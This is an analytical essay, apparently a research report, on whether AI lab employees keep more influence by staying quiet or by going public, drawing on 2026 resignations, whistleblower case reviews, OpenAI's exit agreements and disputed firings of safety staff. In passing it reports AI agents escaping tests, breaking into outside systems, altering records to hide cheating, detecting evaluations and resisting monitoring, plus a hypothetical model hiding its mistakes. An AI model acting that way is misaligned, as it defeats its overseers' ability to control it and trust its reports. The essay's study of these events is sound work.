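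Leike's departure also supports the case for staying, because OpenAI dissolved his team when he left. Gizmodo reports that Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024, and that Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year later. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a "Mission Alignment" team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Leike's. These examples don't show the rate of turnover, because they leave out everyone who stayed, but they should worry an employee who plans to use her influence in five years.

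David Robinson had influence over safety policy at OpenAI, where he worked for three and a half years. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its main rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

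Robinson had some effect at OpenAI. He helped write the rules, which may have contributed to decisions such as the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. But he criticized the company's culture, calling it "broken" in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). He wanted labs to work as carefully as nuclear power plants, but wrote in an essay that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage.

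Robinson's case suggests that an insider can have a lot of influence without being able to change what worries them most. He could shape the framework and the reports, but not how fast the company moved, which seems to have been his main worry. In the model, a person like this may have a high *p* and a low *V*. The case also fits Carlsmith's doubt that Anthropic would do the right thing at serious commercial cost.

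Employees who don't go to the press can still lose their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. By his account, which Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI reprimanded him for this, later fired him for leaking, and told him that he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is right, the risk comes from challenging leaders at all. To avoid it, an employee would have to keep quiet inside the company as well, which would leave her with a job but no influence.

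All of this evidence probably makes inside influence look weaker than it is, because successes are less likely to become public than failures. A researcher who quietly talks her company out of a dangerous release has good reason never to mention it, while one who fails may resign and publish an essay. But the same secrecy means that nobody can check an employee's claim to be influential.

It is also unclear how many lab employees keep quiet to preserve their influence. Nanda says he fears losing influence, but he is one person. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former co-workers "afraid to speak", which sounds more like fear of punishment. The workplace studies did not cover AI labs, and none treated saving influence for later as a separate reason for silence. A useful survey would have lab staff choose between fear, futility and saving their influence as reasons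 for silence, and then report what they had used that influence for in the past year.

An employee can estimate her own influence by listing the decisions she tried to change over the past year, what she asked for, and what the company did. A colleague who knows the work could tell her which changes would have happened anyway. If the company made no other changes she asked for, she has little inside influence to lose by speaking out.

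## Does going public change what labs and governments do?

Jacob Coxon had little influence inside Anthropic to lose when he resigned in September 2026. He had worked there for four months and was "a little-known engineer" until then, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). For someone in that position, the decision to speak publicly depends almost entirely on whether public warnings work.

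### Coxon's warning

Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

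SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automatically improve their own abilities. In an interview with Mills the next day, he said that models were also becoming harder to monitor, and that dealing with models that detect when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

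Coxon therefore disclosed very few new facts. He leaked no document or test result, and the labs had acknowledged the risk of extinction years earlier. Even so, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills put the resignation post at over 115 million views by the following day. Views include people who scrolled past, so far fewer will have read it, but that is still a very large audience for a little-known engineer.

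Some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, did so the next day. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only ways to "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan points out that several researchers had already left AI labs with similar warnings. This time, senior people who still worked at the company confirmed part of the warning. A company can hardly dismiss its head of alignment science as someone who never understood the place, the way it could dismiss a recent hire who quit.

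### What followed

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned nothing broader than a bill on data centres. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress.

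The heads of the labs responded on Saturday 12 September, four days after his posts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The four men had not agreed on what "slow" would mean. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for rules that would favour them. The Associated Press soon reported that putting the agreement into practice would be harder (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

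President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and with OpenAI's president. Under its main terms, each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but its standards are voluntary (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The accord's text allows that Congress or regulators might one day turn them into law.

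These responses differ in how hard they would be to reverse. Congress mostly responded with attention, which can disappear within weeks. The executives' statements and the White House accord were promises. One promise, to give outside evaluators employee-like access, has since changed practice at Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, at OpenAI, though both companies could still end these arrangements. None of this had become federal law when the House went into recess, and in early October the Associated Press was still describing Congress as inactive.

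### How much of this was Coxon's doing

Much had already happened before he posted. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its own models had also escaped from tests and entered real systems. The two disclosures came about a week apart, and both companies paused some evaluations. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* at the end of July. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats wrote to the two companies in August about the escaped agents and called for hearings. By 3 September, Bernie Sanders was already campaigning for a pause on advanced AI.

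The people who acted also gave other reasons. Amodei's essay cited AI's growing role in improving itself, which had accelerated since the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face, according to *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In that attack, more than 1,200 agents had divided up the work on a message board, and some had altered records to hide their cheating. Amodei wrote that over the past few months he had become convinced of the need to slow down. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who asked for a vote on their AI evaluation bill a week after Coxon's posts, also cited rogue agents, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

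Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a chief executive would rather not say that an employee who had just quit forced him to act. But Berkowitz mentions other pressures too: the approaching elections, the unpopularity of data centres, and the companies' fear that legislators would crack down in ways they disliked. By the time of the White House accord, news had also broken that AI agents had entered the systems of several federal agencies, which would have worried officials even if nobody had resigned.

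The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives Coxon too much credit when it says his letter achieved what a decade of hearings and failed bills had not, by uniting three senators behind one safety bill. The same article names Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as earlier insiders whom Congress ignored, which suggests that a resignation and a warning are not enough. Unlike theirs, Coxon's warning came after AI agents had broken into outside companies and won the agreement of the head of alignment science at a leading lab the next day.

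Coxon probably made some difference. The signers of the August letters were all Democrats, but a handful of Republicans joined the calls for action in the days after his posts. Solender links several new bipartisan efforts to the warnings from current and former staff. Most plausibly, the break-ins had made people ready to listen, and Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him gave them something simple to react to. He may have brought Amodei's essay forward by weeks, but there is much less reason to think he changed what it proposed.

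### What AIWI's case review can show

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has made the most direct attempt to find out how often going public works, which a single resignation can't show. It reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and in 2026 published 22 of them, 6 involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. It relied on public sources such as news reports, congressional records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It invited the individuals to comment but did not contact the companies. AIWI did not explain in its announcement why it chose these 22.

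In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found that "some form of company-level change resulted". It also credits some of these cases with changes in law.

| Who | Employer | Concern | Effect, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and other Right to Warn signers | Mostly OpenAI | Contracts that silenced departing staff | Exposed the contracts; helped bring about whistleblower bills |
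| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harms the company knew of and concealed | Shaped online safety laws in the EU and the UK |
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Helped end the project |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Vehicle safety | Contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexualised pictures | Some safety features updated |
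| Timnit Gebru | Google | The company blocked her research on AI risks | Helped bring about a responsible AI unit |

Six successes out of six don't show that going public usually works, since people tend to hear about a disclosure because it had an effect, which alone can make rare successes look common. Suppose 100 employees go public and only 10 change anything. If a successful disclosure has a 60% chance of becoming well known and a failed one has a 5% chance, about 6 successes and 4 or 5 failures will become well known. Someone who studies the famous cases will conclude that going public works about 57% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Picking the best-documented of these cases will probably raise the apparent rate further, because disclosures with consequences leave more documents behind.

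Six cases is also a small sample. Even if AIWI had picked them at random, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate of about 60%. If none of the other cases it reviewed led to any change, the rate across all of them would be below 9%. AIWI could narrow this range by publishing the outcome of every case it reviewed.

"Some form of company-level change" is an easy test to pass. Large companies often revise their products and reorganise their teams, and an update to a content filter counts as much as the end of a whole project. AIWI writes that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and later policy is unknown, but elsewhere in the same announcement it says his case influenced several pieces of legislation. Kokotajlo's is the only named case that mainly concerns a frontier lab and the possibility of catastrophe, so the other five offer limited guidance to someone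 who fears a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Frances Haugen and Shane Jones

Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied internal documents showing that the company knew its products were causing harm. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal* and to American regulators, and in October 2021 she revealed her identity and began testifying to legislators. AIWI says her testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act.

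The European Commission had already proposed the first law in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021, so she did not cause either law to exist. She may have mattered because legislators in both places were deciding how strict to be, and she brought them the company's own research while they could still change the text. When Coxon spoke to Congress, it had many bills but no plan to vote on any of them, and he had no documents to give it.

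Jones achieved much less. While working at Microsoft, he found that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and he reported this to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. Jones may have achieved less because Microsoft could respond with a modest fix, whereas Haugen's documents raised the question of whether Facebook could be trusted to regulate itself. Weak evidence does not explain the difference, since outsiders could check what Jones had found.

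An employee at a frontier lab who warns about one faulty safeguard may get it fixed, which could be all she wants. If she wants a law, she needs legislators who are already writing one, and it will help a great deal if she can show them what the company knew.

### Named and anonymous disclosure

All 16 cases in AIWI's sample of anonymous reports, which covers the twelve months up to February 2026, reached the public through journalists. AIWI believes that anonymous reports from AI insiders now far outnumber named ones.

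A named person can reach the public without a newspaper, as Coxon did. His resignation was newsworthy in itself because he was giving up a job at one of the richest companies in the world. An anonymous source has to interest an editor first, but good enough information can have an effect even if the public never learns who supplied it. In August 2025 an anonymous insider exposed a 200-page Meta document that permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. That was a stronger official response than Coxon got from Congress in his first weeks.

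Anonymity weakens a claim more when no document supports it. In April 2025 unnamed insiders told a newspaper that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days. Readers had to trust the newspaper's judgement of its sources, because they couldn't tell whether those people had run the tests or heard about them secondhand. Having many sources can partly make up for missing names. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described sexual material involving children that the company's Grok model had produced, and so many similar accounts are hard to attribute to one bitter employee.

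A journalist can pass follow-up questions to an anonymous source, but this is slow, and each answer gives the employer another clue to the source's identity. A named witness can answer questions directly. This matters most for claims about future danger, because listeners' confidence in them depends on the speaker's reasoning. Direct questioning can also hurt a witness who argues badly or exaggerates.

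Employees who leak anonymously may still be identified. In February 2026 insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare articles containing leaked information with internal records and work out which employees had seen that information. A tool like this makes a source easier to find, especially if the article closely follows the source's wording.

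A whistleblower can stay anonymous at first and give her name later. Frances Haugen's documents appeared in the newspaper before her name did, and Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram while she was still unidentified. She then identified herself and could explain the documents to legislators. An employee at an AI lab might do the same, provided she has a lawyer and a plan in case the company identifies her, which may happen before she is ready.

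### Influence after leaving

Coxon's clearest influence so far has been in New York. The speaker of the City Council, Julie Menin, invited him to a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills, along with Kokotajlo, who now runs a research group called the AI Futures Project, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Menin said that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). She is promoting her own bills, one of which would reward whistleblowers, but it is fair to say that former employees helped to shape the hearing.

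Coxon told the Council that humanity would probably lose control of AI on the current path, and that companies were building the most powerful technology ever made with the habits of a startup that breaks things and fixes them later. Anyone could have made those claims in public, but an employee could not easily have arranged from inside a lab for company representatives to appear as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

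Menin asked each representative to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, but that 1% and 20% would be equally unacceptable. She added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Menin called this answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News. But the answer was useful, because an employee or a journalist can now ask OpenAI to produce that case for its next model.

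Many others competed for the same attention at the hearing, which lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Business groups kept lobbying after it ended. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections. The Chamber argued that the bills defined AI so broadly that they would cover routine software, that some required businesses to meet standards nobody had yet written, and that a recent state law might make the bills unnecessary. In late October it was still trying to change them. Even if the Council passes every bill, a city can regulate the use of AI within its borders much more easily than the training of a model in California.

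AIWI reports that three of its six named whistleblowers started organisations that now work on AI accountability. This figure has the same weakness as AIWI's success rate, since people who start organisations are easier to remember than people who leave the industry. But it does show that people can still have influence after they leave, though over different kinds of decisions. Kokotajlo, for example, can advise legislators and publish forecasts, but he can't ask OpenAI to repeat a failed test.

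Many of the Democrats who reacted to Coxon spoke of tackling AI in 2027 if they won a majority. By then much of what he knows about Anthropic's models will be out of date, but his account of why people at the company keep building what frightens them should stay relevant longer.

### What would show that a disclosure caused a change

Showing that a disclosure caused a change requires estimating what would have happened if the employee had said nothing. One way is to compare two similar labs, only one of which had a whistleblower. Suppose both had adopted three of ten recommended safeguards the year before the employee went public. A year later, the whistleblower's lab has adopted six and the other lab has adopted five. Two of the three new safeguards at the whistleblower's lab would probably have been adopted anyway, so the disclosure gets credit for one.

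This method fails for Coxon because every lab was affected. The heads of four rival companies endorsed a slowdown on the same day, and all of them had seen both his posts and the summer's break-ins. Dated records would help more. If Amodei had drafted the essay by August, or if Anthropic was already negotiating with METR about access, Coxon affected the timing at most. If nobody had proposed employee-like access before 8 September, the case for his influence would be much stronger. Evaluators with access to internal documents might find out.

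Researchers could also compare disclosures that came out on quiet news days with those that came out when a war or an election filled the news. Because the timing is accidental, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so if companies change more after the quiet-day disclosures, public attention is probably the reason. There are too few cases at AI labs to do this now, but researchers could include other industries.

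For a worried employee, the most useful comparison is between people who go public and people with similar concerns who keep raising them inside. A group like AIWI could record exactly what each person in both groups wants the company to do, before anyone knows the outcome, and check two years later whether the company has done it. A lower success rate among those who go public would not prove that they should have kept their concerns internal, because they have often failed inside already and so may start with the concerns that companies least want to act on.

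## What speaking out costs the employee

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, about ten weeks before the company listed on the stock market. He had worked there for only four months, so he had probably earned few of them outright. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had earned years earlier unless they promised never to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

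OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. These units vested in instalments, and employees would normally expect to keep them once vested. But under OpenAI's terms, the company could cancel vested units if a departing employee didn't sign a release within 60 days. A release is usually a promise not to sue, but this one also contained a permanent non-disparagement agreement. According to AIWI, people who signed could not do anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, or even mention that the agreement existed. Departing employees appear to have faced such terms since 2017.

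The secrecy helped keep the other terms in place, because people who had signed could not warn those who were about to leave, and job applicants could not find out what they would eventually have to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI working mainly on forecasting, announced in April 2024 that he had left. He didn't mention at first that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He confirmed this on the online forum LessWrong on 11 May, and said that the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, so the family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still bound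 by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in *Vox*. AIWI reports that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and the company told former staff in a memo that it never had. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but *Vox* then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it.

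If the memo was accurate, nobody lost their units, but the threat of losing them kept people quiet for about seven years. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, while only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Someone who refused to sign in 2021, with no journalist interested, could not have known the company would back down. Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units largely because he talked about the contract, but he had little reason to expect that when he refused to sign.

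Even after OpenAI promised not to cancel units, it could still prevent staff from turning their units into money. The company was privately owned, so staff could sell only when it organised a sale and let them take part. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had changed its rules to treat current and former employees alike in these sales.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

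In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, which prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to *The Washington Post*, the whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

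The rule suits this kind of complaint because the Commission doesn't have to find an employee who stayed silent. In its first case under the rule, against the engineering company KBR in 2015, it knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped from reporting. It has also applied the rule to a private company, fining the energy firm Monolith Resources $225,000 in 2023 over its separation agreements. A fine of that size would matter very little to OpenAI, though an order to rewrite its contracts might matter more. The rule covers only reports about breaches of securities law, so it wouldn't cover an employee's fear that a model could help someone build a weapon unless the company had misled investors about the danger.

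AIWI notes that nobody has disclosed whether the Commission acted on the complaint. Five senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. That figure would help to show the effect of the consent requirement, but a low number would be hard to interpret because the employees most worried about retaliation would have been the least likely to ask.

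### Shares after a stock market listing

For most lab employees, the main financial risk is now losing their unvested shares. OpenAI, which Altman said would not go public in 2026, still controls when its staff can sell. A former Anthropic employee can sell her vested shares on the stock exchange, usually after a "lock-up" of several months in which insiders may not sell, so Anthropic can't punish her by leaving her out of a sale.

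The listing gives her other reasons to hesitate. If her disclosure lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with Anthropic's average holding of just over $40 million would lose about $2 million, roughly what Kokotajlo risked. But she would keep 95% of her shares' value, while he stood to lose most of what his family owned. A recent recruit would lose less from a falling price, but she could lose nearly all her shares if she were dismissed, because they have yet to vest.

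An employee who sells her shares before speaking out could get into legal trouble, because American law restricts trading on important information that investors don't have. An undisclosed test failure serious enough to justify a public warning could well count. If she plans to give only her opinion of the industry, the risk is lower, but she should still get legal advice before selling.

During the lock-up, when employees cannot sell their shares, an employee can be very rich on paper but unable to use that wealth to pay a lawyer. Some worried staff may decide to wait until the lock-up ends. If several well-known people leave Anthropic in the months after that, they may have become more alarmed, or they may simply be able to afford to leave.

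### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

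Each of them says that OpenAI gave a different reason.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access, and she reported her mistake |

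Korbak says the company told him this verbally and put nothing in writing. By his account, the head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR quotes Balesni as calling the reason for their dismissal "pretextual". He invited OpenAI to write to the three with specific concerns, but said he did not expect it to do so.

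Wang's account is the most detailed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, she said she had needed the inbox for recruiting and later asked IT to remove her access, but IT failed to do so. By her account, she once clicked on a confidential message accidentally and owned up to the executive almost at once. OpenAI could check most of this against its own records, including the date of her request to IT, but it has not publicly confirmed or denied her account.

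A week after the news broke, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed throughout. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. They asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in auditors, and let its safety researchers continue to talk openly with researchers outside the company.

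OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company told reporters that they had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader praised their contributions in an internal memo and agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI denied that it fires people for raising concerns. It did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

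### What remains unproven

OpenAI has never said what information it believes the three mishandled. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Those details could be very useful to a hacker, so a company would have good reason to protect them. But an outside evaluator might also need some of them to work out how a swarm of agents had escaped from a test.

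Both sides may be describing the same events. OpenAI says the policies were clear. The three say that during the Hugging Face investigation, internal policies "were being developed in real time". If the three are right, Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them in August and still have broken the ones OpenAI applied in September. An email from before the disputed messages that set out what METR was allowed to see would help settle this. Changing policies would be a much weaker defence for Wang, because her dispute is about one inbox.

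Critics point to the timing of the dismissals. Koch and two co-authors note that OpenAI dismissed the three less than three weeks after Altman praised giving evaluators employee-like access. The dismissals also came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord. The timing looks bad for the company, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. An investigation could have begun some time before Altman spoke, and a company planning to punish staff for talking to evaluators would have been foolish to do it that week.

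OpenAI evidently tolerated a good deal of public speech, which counts against the simplest version of the researchers' case. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and no outlet has reported mass dismissals among them. The three researchers posted publicly in September about slowing down or about safety, but so did other people in the industry. But the three had done more than sign letters. Korbak and Balesni had investigated the company's most embarrassing failure, and Balesni's dealings with other companies could have led to limits on how OpenAI builds its models.

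Their fear about METR has not come true so far, since OpenAI included METR in the November pilot of embedded assessments. That makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the researchers to get rid of METR. But the company may have found it harder to drop METR after so much publicity.

At the end of October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. According to the lawmakers, that reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests months before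 the Hugging Face break-in.

News reports on the dispute in October mention no lawsuit by any of the three. A legal claim might force OpenAI to produce its investigation file, but it would be difficult to win. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told readers he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He said this did not make the dismissals right, and withheld judgement until more facts came out.

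### Earlier disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two other researchers over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* identifies Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked part of the time on safety. The company had investigated internally, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

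Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had sent a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also blamed his security memo to the board. OpenAI denies that the memo was the cause and has said that it disagrees with many of his other claims. Mowshowitz thought that, if Aschenbrenner's account was true, the company's personnel department had admitted to punishing a whistleblower.

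Like Balesni, he says that he took out the sensitive details before sharing something with outside researchers, and that the company dismissed him anyway. OpenAI may use vague confidentiality rules against people it finds troublesome. Or safety researchers may be poor judges of what their employer needs to keep secret, and may sincerely believe they removed all the secrets when they missed one.

The third case did not involve a leak. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The company told her it was dismissing her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders have even less evidence for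 judging this case than the leak cases, because a fair investigation of discrimination has to protect the privacy of the people involved.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that she raised a concern, that the people who punished her knew about it, and that they punished her because of it. The first two are often easy to show. For example, everyone relevant at OpenAI presumably knew that Korbak was talking to METR.

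Safety staff find it unusually hard to prove that they were dismissed for reporting a danger, because one act can be both a report and a breach of confidentiality. Suppose a researcher sends an outside evaluator a confidential test log that shows a model hiding its mistakes. A manager who dismisses her can truthfully say it was for sending the document. An engineer who complains to his own boss about a faulty aircraft part does not give his employer this excuse.

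A company can also enforce real rules selectively. Suppose one employee in five has broken some rule about sensitive information in the past year, mostly in small ways. If managers order an investigation only when somebody annoys them, they will still find a violation in about a fifth of cases. Each dismissal would then be for something the employee had done, but it would also be retaliation, because the company would not have investigated a more agreeable colleague.

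An honest company could also dismiss several safety researchers for breaking information rules. Safety researchers deal with outsiders more than most staff do and handle more alarming material, so they would probably break these rules more often even if nobody resented their opinions. A string of such dismissals is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the company punished them for their opinions.

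The best evidence of whether a dismissal was retaliation would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. Dismissing a safety researcher for sharing material would look like retaliation if the company had only warned a product manager who sent similar material to a supplier, but its explanation would be much more convincing if it had dismissed both. The employee doesn't have the company's records of such cases. Casar and his colleagues asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, which it can simply deny. They would learn more by asking how it had treated everyone who had broken the same rules.

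A dismissed employee is worse off when the company gives its reasons only by word of mouth. A company that puts its reasons in writing can't easily change them later, and if it does, the employee can use the change as evidence. A company may have innocent reasons for saying little in public, since a detailed explanation could expose the information it wanted to protect or might lead to a defamation claim. But neither risk stops it from writing privately to the person it dismissed, as Balesni asked OpenAI to do.

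OpenAI's security team had reportedly looked for leakers by using a version of ChatGPT to match news articles against internal records. Constantin writes that in the 2026 case, the company reportedly went further and checked the researchers' personal phones. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood was one of the two groups that OpenAI had let examine its records for six days after the break-in. It is unclear whether the researchers volunteered their phones or felt they had to hand them over.

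Disappearing messages are weak evidence that an employee leaked secrets. A leaker would want the messages gone, but many people who work on AI security use the setting out of habit. The setting can also hurt an innocent employee, who can't later show that the deleted messages were harmless. But if she copies work messages and files to prove her innocence, she may breach confidentiality. The safest record is probably one she makes openly, by asking her manager in writing for permission before she shares anything and describing the material without attaching it. If she later loses access to that email, a lawyer can at least request it by date.

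### How common retaliation is

General surveys differ widely on how often employees who report wrongdoing face retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants, surveyed federal employees in 2010. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified said they had suffered threats or reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit that surveys workers across the economy, found that the share of Americans who said they had faced retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020. In a 1999 paper on known whistleblowers, Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found that about two thirds had lost their jobs or retired under pressure.

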